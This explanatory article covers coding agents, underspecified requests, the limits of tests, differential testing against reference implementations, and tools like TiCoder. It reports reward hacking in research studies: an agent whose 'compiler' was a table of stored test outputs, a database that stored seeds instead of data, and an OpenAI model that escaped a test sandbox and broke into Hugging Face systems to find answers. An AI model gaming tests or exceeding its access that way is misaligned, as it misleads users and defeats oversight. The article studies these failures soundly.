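The formula also assumes that each input has only one correct output. If the user doesn't care about order, both [3, 1] and [1, 3] are right, and the error is 0 even though the programs often disagree. Valentin and colleagues' claim that their method never raises a false alarm depends on this assumption, which often fails for short requests. For those requests, disagreement is better evidence of an open question than of a mistake. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, treats disagreement as a sign of an open question and asks the user to judge the disputed outputs.

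Valentin and colleagues tried the method on 16 models and two collections of short Python problems, with ten programs per problem and 1,000 inputs. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the problems with errors in the first collection and 66% in the second. Agreement was only weak evidence of correctness. In the first collection, the average error was 30% over all problems and 19% on those where the programs never disagreed. In the second, the figures were 11% and 5%.

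More variety among the programs raises the detection rate. For GPT-4o on the first collection, the rate rose from 72% to 81% when the number of programs went from ten to fifty. It rose from 54% to 81% when the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, went from 0.2 to 1. But Zhu and colleagues found almost no variety in their agents' default designs. All 60 runs without existing code to copy returned the ID as a number. Comparing those programs would not have shown the user that there was a choice, even with an agent from another company added.

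### Programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

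*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 tests before the main trial of a million inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of those inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the paper's test statistic implies that independent programs would have done so on about 126. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

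Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared mistakes came from an ambiguous specification, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Later papers sometimes get this wrong. For example, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes that the 1986 experiment found. The experiment shows that people make the same mistakes when the request is clear. They would plausibly also make the same guesses when it is unclear, but the experiment didn't test this.

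Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) and got a similar result. Of 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, 27 never failed in the next million. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected by chance. The most common fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification didn't say how to compare two nearly equal angles.

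Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But two programs that share a mistake outvote the third, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

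All three experiments used requests with a known right answer. When the request leaves the answer open, a majority vote picks the most common default, which may not be what the user wants.

### When a silent guess is good enough

An agent that asked about every open case would frustrate users. A request to remove duplicates raises at least six questions, and many users could write the line of code themselves in the time it takes to answer them. The usual answer is often right because most users want the same thing, and agents that copy nearby code keep a project consistent. Many users have no opinion about the order of a list until they see it. If they dislike the result, an agent can usually change it in a few minutes.

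But users can only correct choices they notice. A password-reset link that keeps working after use looks the same as one that works once, until somebody tries the link in an old email. If the agent had mentioned the choice, the owner could have objected. Chen and colleagues also point out that an early wrong guess can carry over into later design, code and tests, where it takes much more than a few minutes to fix. Since different agents share many defaults, the same bad guess can end up in thousands of programs, whereas one programmer's odd habit usually affects only a few.

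An agent should ask the user a question when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that it would otherwise guess wrong, *L* is the time a wrong guess would take to fix, and *c* is the time the question takes. If a question takes one minute and a list in the wrong order takes five minutes to fix, the agent should ask only if it is more than 20% likely to guess wrong. If a wrong refund rule takes ten hours to sort out, it should ask even if the risk is only 1 in 500. So neither always asking nor never asking makes sense, and the agents that asked in no sessions were surely asking too little on tasks that lacked important information.

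The agent has to estimate *p*, which is difficult because a widely shared default makes a wrong guess look unlikely. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes two signals for when to ask. The first is that plausible readings of the request lead to different behaviour, which an agent can miss if it thinks of only one reading. The second is that a case goes beyond anything people have already decided. For example, an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 should check with someone before its first refund of $1,000 or more, however confident it is.

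An agent can also pick defaults, carry on, and list its choices at the end. This avoids interruptions and lets the user see the choices and object to them. But users may not read a long list, and the list will leave out any choices the agent didn't identify as choices.

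## What goes wrong when tests stand in for the specification?

Users who can't review every choice an agent makes often use tests to decide whether the work is finished. The agent writes a program, runs the tests, and edits the code in response to the error messages until every test passes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that the requirements and the tests stay fixed during this loop, and the agent changes only the program.

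The loop works well for whatever the tests cover, because each failure shows the agent an input it got wrong. The agent gets no such feedback about other inputs, so the program's behaviour on them depends on the agent's defaults and on side effects of the edits it made to pass the tests. For example, a program that passes the ordinary test for removing duplicates may have any of the 32 behaviours that the test allows.

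Suppose a program is wrong on a share *ε* of all inputs, and a tester picks *k* inputs at random. The program passes every test with probability

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) gives the example of a bug that affects one input in 10,000. A run of 1,000 random tests misses it about 90% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 30,000 tests.

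Good testers deliberately try empty lists, ties and very large numbers, which makes familiar kinds of bug much easier to catch, but they still have to think of the case. Java's binary search used to find the middle of an array by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In an array of more than about a billion elements, that sum can be too large for the type of integer that holds it. The bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody had tested an array that big.

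The formula also assumes that nobody fitted the program to the tests, but an agent in the loop does just that. A program that only stores the right answers to 1,000 tests passes all of them, even if it is wrong on every other input. So a test the agent has worked from is much weaker evidence than a held-out test, which the agent doesn't see while it works.

### How much visible tests miss

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-out tests to measure how much visible tests miss. Coding agents were asked to build 30 programs from written descriptions. The programs ranged from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. Most visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests mainly combine features, as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues say these combinations add no requirements to the description, and supply a reference program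 for each task that passes both sets of tests.

A program's gap is the percentage of visible tests it passes minus the percentage of held-out tests it passes. For example, a program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests has a gap of 65 percentage points. A small gap doesn't always mean the program works, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The agents ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Nearly all of them did very well on the visible tests, so those scores hardly separated good programs from bad ones, but the held-out scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores on average, but none had a gap of zero. The gap for Claude Code running Opus 4.6 was between 43 and 48 points.

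Longer programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. On that trend, doubling the length adds about 8 points. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000.

The trend is loose, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues think length matters mainly because longer programs have more places where features interact, and these multiply faster than the features do.

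The table gives the scores of four programs from the paper.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | Features fail when combined |
| C compiler, early version | 53% | 43% | Unfinished |
| C compiler, version the search selected | 97% | 0% | Contains stored answers instead of a compiler |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | Accepts invalid programs |

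The database had the most common kind of failure. SQL is a language for asking questions of a database, such as which departments have more than ten employees. To answer this, the program must join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the rows by department, and keep only the groups with more than ten rows. The agent had written separate code for each step, and each piece passed its tests, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join.

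The third program is the most blatant case of cheating in the paper. It was supposed to be a compiler, which translates source code into something a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in that table and produced code that printed the saved output. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which is the second program. The software managing the run selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

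Such exploits were rare. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that mishandled edge cases and features that didn't work together accounted for far more of the failures. They still call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. The term is misleading for the SQL database, whose agent they acknowledge wasn't hacking deliberately.

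Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000 lines of Claude's C Compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passes all of the more than 900 programs in a well-known GCC test collection. Its lower score on the held-out tests came almost entirely from invalid programs. For instance, it accepted a program that gives three arguments to a function with two parameters, and one that declares the same variable twice. GCC rejects both. The GCC collection checks that a compiler handles valid programs correctly, so a compiler can pass it without rejecting anything.

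### A database that didn't store its data

In another case, the cheating at first looked like a performance breakthrough. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which agents write key-value stores specialized for a particular use. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents try to make each store handle as many requests per second as possible.

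On one benchmark, the speed hadn't improved for about twelve rounds, then jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to fetch saved values.

The benchmark used artificial data, and computed each value from its key and a short number called a seed. The agent noticed this, and its program stored a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, then recomputed the value whenever a test requested it. The result was always right, so the correctness checks passed. In the paper's main experiments, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 gigabytes, while their seeds would take up 4. The seeds fit in memory, so the program didn't have to read from a much slower disk. But the database would have been useless for real data, such as customers' addresses, which can't be recomputed from a seed.

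*Reality Is the Final Verifier*, which shares several authors with the original paper, attributes the failure to predictable test values and to the lack of a written requirement that the database keep whatever values its users supply. The second point is debatable, because the example specification in the original paper requires a read to return the last value written. The program broke that rule for ordinary data, and the tests didn't show it. But the specification also described the benchmark's workload and invited the agent to specialize for it, without stating how far that could go.

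A second shortcut from the same project shows how hard it can be to tell a hack from a legitimate optimization. Databases usually run each key through a calculation, called a hash function, to decide where to put its value. One agent skipped this and used the key itself as the position, which was faster. It worked because the keys in the test data were whole numbers with few gaps between them. If the keys had been names or widely spaced numbers, different keys would have landed in the same position and the database would have returned wrong values. Liu and colleagues treat this as a hack, but say it would be a legitimate optimization if the user really had such keys and the specification included that fact.

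Jitskit also failed in ways that didn't involve a shortcut. Liu and colleagues once specified a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, assuming that any reasonable design would leave some room to work in. The agent built a database that used all 8 before receiving any requests, and it ran out of memory within 30 seconds. After the researchers added a field for spare memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free.

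### Why the remedies differ

The missing data was an exploit because it helped the agent's score. The database would have lost its sixfold gain if it had actually stored its values. The memory failure was an oversight, since the other database would have kept running and scored better if it had left some memory free.

The same bug can be a mistake or reward hacking. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* discusses locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time. An agent may forget a lock, and the tests may happen to miss it. Or it may remove the locks to make the program faster, and pass because no test changes the same data from two places at once. The second case is reward hacking by the paper's definition, even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

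An oversight is usually easy to fix once someone notices it. The user can state the missing requirement or add a test for it, and the agent has no incentive to resist. Zhao and colleagues tried this by giving agents visible tests that combined features. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but that task had only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents had trouble building the combinations even when the visible tests included them. On the C compiler, it grew by 25 points.

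Adding visible tests does much less to stop an exploit, because the agent that stored answers for its C compiler could have added the new answers to the table. A written rule may help, but the score still rewards breaking it, so the score has to change. Liu and colleagues recommend using test values that contain fresh randomness hidden from the program, and restarting the database to check that the values are still there, which makes storing the data the easiest way to pass.

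Somebody also has to look for exploits that the tests don't yet block. In Jitskit, a second agent reads the code every few rounds, looks for behaviour that passes the tests but violates what the specification was meant to require, and writes new tests to catch it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on short programming problems, and that held-out tests added little. Zhao and colleagues relied on held-out tests, but the two findings don't conflict because the two groups were mostly looking for different things. A table of stored answers is obvious to anyone who reads the code, while an oversight such as the C compiler's missing error checks is much harder to see because there is no suspicious code to find.

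Asking an agent to check itself is less reliable. In an earlier study that the SpecBench paper reprints, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up code for graphics chips. In 78.5% of cases, the code ran faster in isolation but didn't make a complete program faster. That rate fell to 59.1% when the agents reviewed their own work for signs of hacking after each improvement. On a second set of tasks, which included scheduling and packing, the same kind of review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The study counted any gain that didn't carry over as hacking, so these rates include innocent failures.

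Exploits may also have become more common since Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, reran the SWE-bench Pro benchmark after blocking ways for agents to find leaked answers. Opus 4.6, the Claude model that Zhao and colleagues tested, lost less than 1 point. The newer Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. Some of the drop could have other causes, since a stricter setup may also remove tools that agents use legitimately. But it would be risky to assume that exploits are still rare because they were rare with older models.

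In an extreme case from July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of the isolated environment where it was taking a cybersecurity test. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* reports that the model then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The paper's main remedy is to block the test environment's internet access and check that the block works, though clearer instructions might also have helped.

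### Tests that enforce unstated choices

Tests can also be too strong. This often happens when somebody writes tests for one particular solution and then uses them to judge others.

SWE-bench, for years one of the main benchmarks for coding agents, uses tests to decide whether a fix is correct. Each task is an issue that a developer already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the developer's fix made pass, along with older tests that check that everything else still works. The agent doesn't see any of the tests used to judge its fix.

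OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that one function ignored its "copy" setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent could reasonably make the setting work or remove it. The project's developers decided to keep it temporarily and warn people that it no longer had any use. The test requires the exact wording of this warning, including the number of the version in which the setting would be removed. The developers had settled on that wording in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so even an agent that guessed the right solution would almost certainly fail.

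To find out how common such tasks were, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI used the most critical of the three reviews. The reviewers judged that 38.3% of the tasks had seriously underspecified requests and that 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems.

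At least 31.1% of all tasks must have had both faults (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3), even if every discarded task had at least one of them. So at least four in five of the underspecified requests also had tests that might reject a valid solution. This makes sense, because a test written for one developer's fix is likely to check for that developer's choices on whatever the request left open.

OpenAI admits that its method probably discarded some good tasks, since one strict reviewer could reject a task. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks but 33.2% of the 500 that OpenAI kept as SWE-bench Verified. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Where many tasks were unfair, a low score reflected the tests as much as the agent's ability.

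The review did less about tests that were too weak. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* cites a later study in which 7.8% of the solutions that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct failed other tests written by the projects' developers. Amrollahi and colleagues describe another project that used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and found 92 wrong solutions that had passed the original tests. They also report that on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, a stronger set of tests rejected about a third of the solutions that had passed the original set.

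The harm done by tests that are too strong is harder to notice when the agent can see them. In the scikit-learn task, an agent with access to the test could copy the warning word for word and pass. A user who wanted the setting to work would then get a program that passes all its tests but doesn't do what they wanted.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The people who maintain a project may reject code that passes its tests. In 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review changes written by AI. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

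Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Across all tasks, including those where the model failed the tests, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

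The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes didn't fix the problem or had bugs, and others broke other parts of the project. The tests were too weak to catch either. The third reason was poor code quality, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers care about quality because somebody will have to read and modify the code later, but requests rarely mention it and tests of a program's behaviour can't detect it. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Claude models.

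The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments from a maintainer and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But the review was lenient in some ways, since METR asked the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking new tests, which the projects would normally require.

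METR had published a smaller comparison in August 2025, in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The maintainers' reviews of human work suggest that even better tests couldn't match every maintainer's decisions, because maintainers disagree with each other. They rejected about a third of the human-written changes their own projects had once accepted, even though they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. METR attributes part of this to personal judgment about the final details.

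## Can an existing program serve as the specification?

When somebody wants a copy of an existing program, the original can settle most of the edge cases. To find out what the copy should do with an empty list, an agent can run the original on one. A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour people take as the definition of correct.

Let *r*(*x*) be the reference implementation's output for input *x*. A new program *p* is correct if *p*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) for every *x*. Unlike a short request or a few dozen tests, this specification leaves no case open, as long as the reference implementation always gives the same output for the same input. This is a large part of why coding agents do so well at copying programs and porting them (rewriting them in another language). But the reference implementation's mistakes also become part of the specification.

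### Differential testing

Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a person has to judge each test output unless a machine can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Differential testing avoids this by running two programs on the same input and comparing the results. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) describes using it on C compilers and recommends it for checking a new version that must behave identically to the software it replaces.

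Suppose an agent ports the Python line for removing duplicates to Java, then runs both programs on random lists. Both return [2, 1] for [2, 1, 2], so nobody needs to look at that case. For a list of forty values containing both 1 and 1.0, the Python program returns a shorter list than the Java program. The agent deletes values from the input as long as the outputs still differ, until only [1, 1.0] is left. This short input makes it easy to see that Python treats the two values as equal and Java's collections don't. The agent fixes the Java version, saves [1, 1.0] as a permanent test, and starts again with new lists.

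Nobody had to think of asking whether 1 and 1.0 are duplicates, but the question came up only because the generator produced a list containing both. A generator that made only integers would have missed it. McKeeman had the same difficulty with compilers, which reject random characters almost immediately, so he built generators at seven levels of quality. The highest level wrote whole programs that compiled, ran and printed their results. Even the second level found bugs, including a compiler that failed on a number with too many leading zeros.

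Agents can carry out much of this cycle by themselves. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents rebuild 25 programs that they can run but whose code they can't read. The new program must print exactly what the original prints, and Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agents. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch thinks would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

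These programs are open source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch doubts that this explains most of the results, since agents rebuilt some programs that the models showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others that the models had memorized. The news site The Decoder reported that when the benchmark came out, the best model solved 56% of the tasks and no model solved the most complex ones. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that on ProgramBench, a similar benchmark from Meta, agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program to find out what it did. The documentation covered only part of the program's behaviour.

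### Long tasks made of short steps

Comparing two outputs takes almost no compute, so an agent can repeat the cycle thousands of times. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that cheap checking had greatly extended what agents can do ("SWE" stands for software engineering). He estimated that public models with a good setup had about an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person between a month and several years, provided it was easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas. For a 90% chance, the task would have to be much shorter.

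According to Greenblatt, the agent first develops a set of tests and then spends a huge amount of time improving its program against them. It makes many bad decisions, but the tests expose enough of them for it to recover. He tried this on two projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the resulting programs approached or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features.

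Agents seemed especially good at writing drop-in replacements for existing software. On less well-specified work, Greenblatt often found that the main bottleneck was "taste" or judgment, meaning the ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He thinks this is improving substantially more slowly than agents' other abilities. Brooker, in *What's Easy Now?*, predicts that system software will eventually be easier for agents to build than websites, because people have to judge whether a website is easy to use, and people are slow and inconsistent.

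One respondent to Greenblatt argued that the length of these tasks overstates their difficulty. A company with an endless supply of programmers, each of whom worked on the project for a few days and then left, could rebuild a large program without anybody understanding the whole of it. Each newcomer could pick one failing test, run the reference implementation to see what should happen, write a fix, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. So a project that takes a year may require no more skill than a task that takes a few days. The respondent also predicted that such a team would make a huge number of mistakes in behavior the tests didn't cover, and would write code that was hard to maintain.

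Greenblatt agreed with much of this but noted that an agent limited to short steps could still get a lot done. If the reply is right, agents' success at copying programs is weak evidence that they will succeed on projects with no reference implementation, where a newcomer who picks up a task cannot look up what the program should do.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

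The agents had two standards of correctness, the original Zig code and Bun's test suite. For each file, two reviewing agents compared the Rust version with the Zig original. The test suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, they make about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the Rust version only after every test had passed on every platform, and says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

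The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently in each. Sumner explains four of them, all since fixed.

| Detail | Zig version | Rust version | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step inside a debugging check | Always runs | Runs only in the debugging version | Live updates failed in some web projects |
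| Text with an odd number of bytes, in a format that uses two at a time | Ignores the last byte | Crashes | Reading the text stopped the whole program |
| Number of long file names it can store | 8.4 million | 270,272 | Some real projects hit the limit |
| Colour markers in messages | Converted before names go in | Converted afterwards | The package "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

The lower limit on file names came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. It also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the old version would have silently written past the end of a list, but the new one stopped with an error.

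In another case, the Rust version failed a test because it needed less space than the old version. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error, because the old version ran out of space at that depth. The Rust version read the file successfully. Judging by its name, the test was meant to ensure that Bun reported an error instead of crashing. Reading the file also avoids the crash, so the test was too strict in requiring the new version to have the old one's limit.

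Sumner didn't want an exact copy anyway. The first Rust release fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. For example, the old version leaked about 3 MB each time it bundled a certain project. After bundling it 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory, against 609 MB for the new one. Comparing the two versions' bundles wouldn't have revealed this leak, because it affects memory use, not output.

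### A C compiler checked against GCC

Claude's C Compiler, which accepted invalid programs in Zhao and colleagues' tests, also had a reference implementation, GCC. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a GCC-compatible compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The agents had no internet access and couldn't translate GCC's code. Zhao and colleagues describe continuous human supervision, but Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention. He did keep designing new tests as he noticed new kinds of mistake. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

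Existing compiler tests were the first standard of correctness, and the compiler eventually passed 99% of the tests in most collections. The kernel was harder because it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' work. Carlini therefore compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down the search. This let agents fix different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini had to look for such pairs too.

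These checks missed some basic bugs. John Regehr's research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, and somebody tried two of them, Csmith and YARPGen, on the compiler. It silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then examined the compiler himself. One of the failing programs he found and shortened divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1,119,164,001. The first number is larger than 2,147,483,647, the maximum for a signed 32-bit integer, and many of the bugs involved confusion between signed and unsigned numbers.

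Regehr gave each shortened program to OpenAI's Codex, with GCC and another established compiler as references and no further guidance. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs revealed no more wrong results. The Csmith test is better evidence because Codex hadn't worked from any Csmith programs. If the compiler still got more than one in 60,000 Csmith programs wrong, the chance of finding no errors in that many would be less than 4%. But Csmith and YARPGen use only part of C. Carlini also reports that the compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and comparing printed results can't detect that.

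GCC isn't always right either. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes three years of testing with Csmith, which found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested turned some valid programs into wrong code without warning. So if a program behaves differently under two compilers, at least one may be wrong, and somebody has to consult the C standard to find out which.

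### Behaviour that nobody chose

The C standard doesn't always settle what a program should do. Codex went badly wrong on one of Regehr's programs, which contained undefined behaviour, meaning that the standard lets the compiler do anything with it. McKeeman's system reran suspicious tests with extra checks and discarded any that broke the standard's rules. That works for testing a compiler, but someone porting a C program can't discard the parts that may have undefined behaviour.

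In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the security firm Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. All three wrote the obvious translation, `return n + 1`. On most computers, the C function's integer type can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that is undefined behaviour. Python's integers have no such limit, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648. Whether that is right depends on what the original programmer intended.

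| What the C programmer relied on | What the Python version should do at 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|
| The number never gets that large | Anything, since the case never comes up |
| The result wraps around | Return −2,147,483,648 |
| The program stops | Report an error |

Comparing the two programs on random inputs would almost certainly miss the difference. Only one of the 2<sup>32</sup> possible inputs triggers it, so 200,000 random tests have about a 0.005% chance of trying it. A tester who deliberately included the largest value would see the programs disagree, but would learn only what the C program does with one compiler and one group of settings.

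Trail of Bits concludes that a model can't translate the function exactly without knowing what the programmer expected. That is true if the model has only the source code. An agent that can also run the compiled program could copy its behavior, and other software that depends on that behavior would keep working. But if the function counts items in a warehouse, a stock level of minus two billion is probably a bug, and the copy would preserve it. By Hyrum's law, some user may depend on that result, and the agent can't tell from the code or its output whether one does.

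The opposite mistake is to treat deliberate behaviour as an accident. Trail of Bits makes Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one project into another. It crashed for a user whose project contained two files with names that differed only in capital letters. The user's Mac treated the names as the same, which caused an error in another program, and Vendetect passed that error on. The user asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, which can use up memory in Python if it goes too deep, and rewrote it. The function could only call itself a few times, so the bug Claude tried to fix did not exist. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any results.

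Here the old version would have been a good reference. Running both versions on any project with copied code would have shown that the new one found nothing, and the existing unit tests did fail on it. But the old version didn't show how to handle the case that caused the original problem, because it produced a long and confusing error report when given the two file names. The maintainer eventually decided what the program should do and added a clearer message.

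### When the new program should behave differently

People who pay for a new program usually want it to behave differently from the old one on some inputs. Let *D* be the set of those inputs. For any input *x* outside *D*, the new program's output *p*(*x*) must still equal the old program's output *r*(*x*). The new program needs a separate specification for inputs in *D*, and the old program can't be used to determine which inputs those are.

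Suppose the online shop's old program refunds the full price of any returned item, but the owner wants the port to refund the difference between what the customer paid and what the remaining items would have cost on their own. The customer who paid $100 for two $60 items and returns one should now get $40 instead of $60. A customer who buys three of these items pays $160. If they return one, the other two would have cost $100 with the discount, so the refund should still be $60, and any other amount is a bug in the port.

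If the change affects 5% of the orders in a test, 200,000 comparisons produce about 10,000 differences that the owner wanted, and a few real mistakes could easily go unnoticed among them. Writing down the new rule lets the computer report only the unexpected differences. The owner still has to work out the rule, including for returns the old program never handled. If the new shop accepts gift cards, for example, somebody must decide whether a refund goes to the card or to the customer's bank account.

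## How can undecided cases be found and put to a person?

The shop's old program can't show where a refund should go when the customer paid with a gift card. The owner could decide in a few seconds, but only after someone has noticed the case and described it clearly. Coding agents seldom do this unprompted, so researchers and companies have built tools that look for undecided cases and turn them into questions.

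### Questions from programs that disagree

TiCoder has a language model write several versions of a program, then asks the user about inputs on which the versions disagree. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the system, and *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested it with programmers.

The user starts by describing a function in a sentence or two. The model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and looks for the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If *a* candidates pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is

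min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the candidates all pass or all fail. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether its output is right.

The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". After a "yes", TiCoder discards the candidates that fail the test, and after a "no" it discards those that pass. "Undefined" means the function need not handle this input, such as −4 for a square root function, so TiCoder discards nothing. After each answer, it picks another test. At the end the user gets the remaining programs and the approved tests, which can catch mistakes in later versions.

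Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. In one proposed test, [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user answers "yes". In another, [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], and the user answers "no", because each shared value should appear only once.

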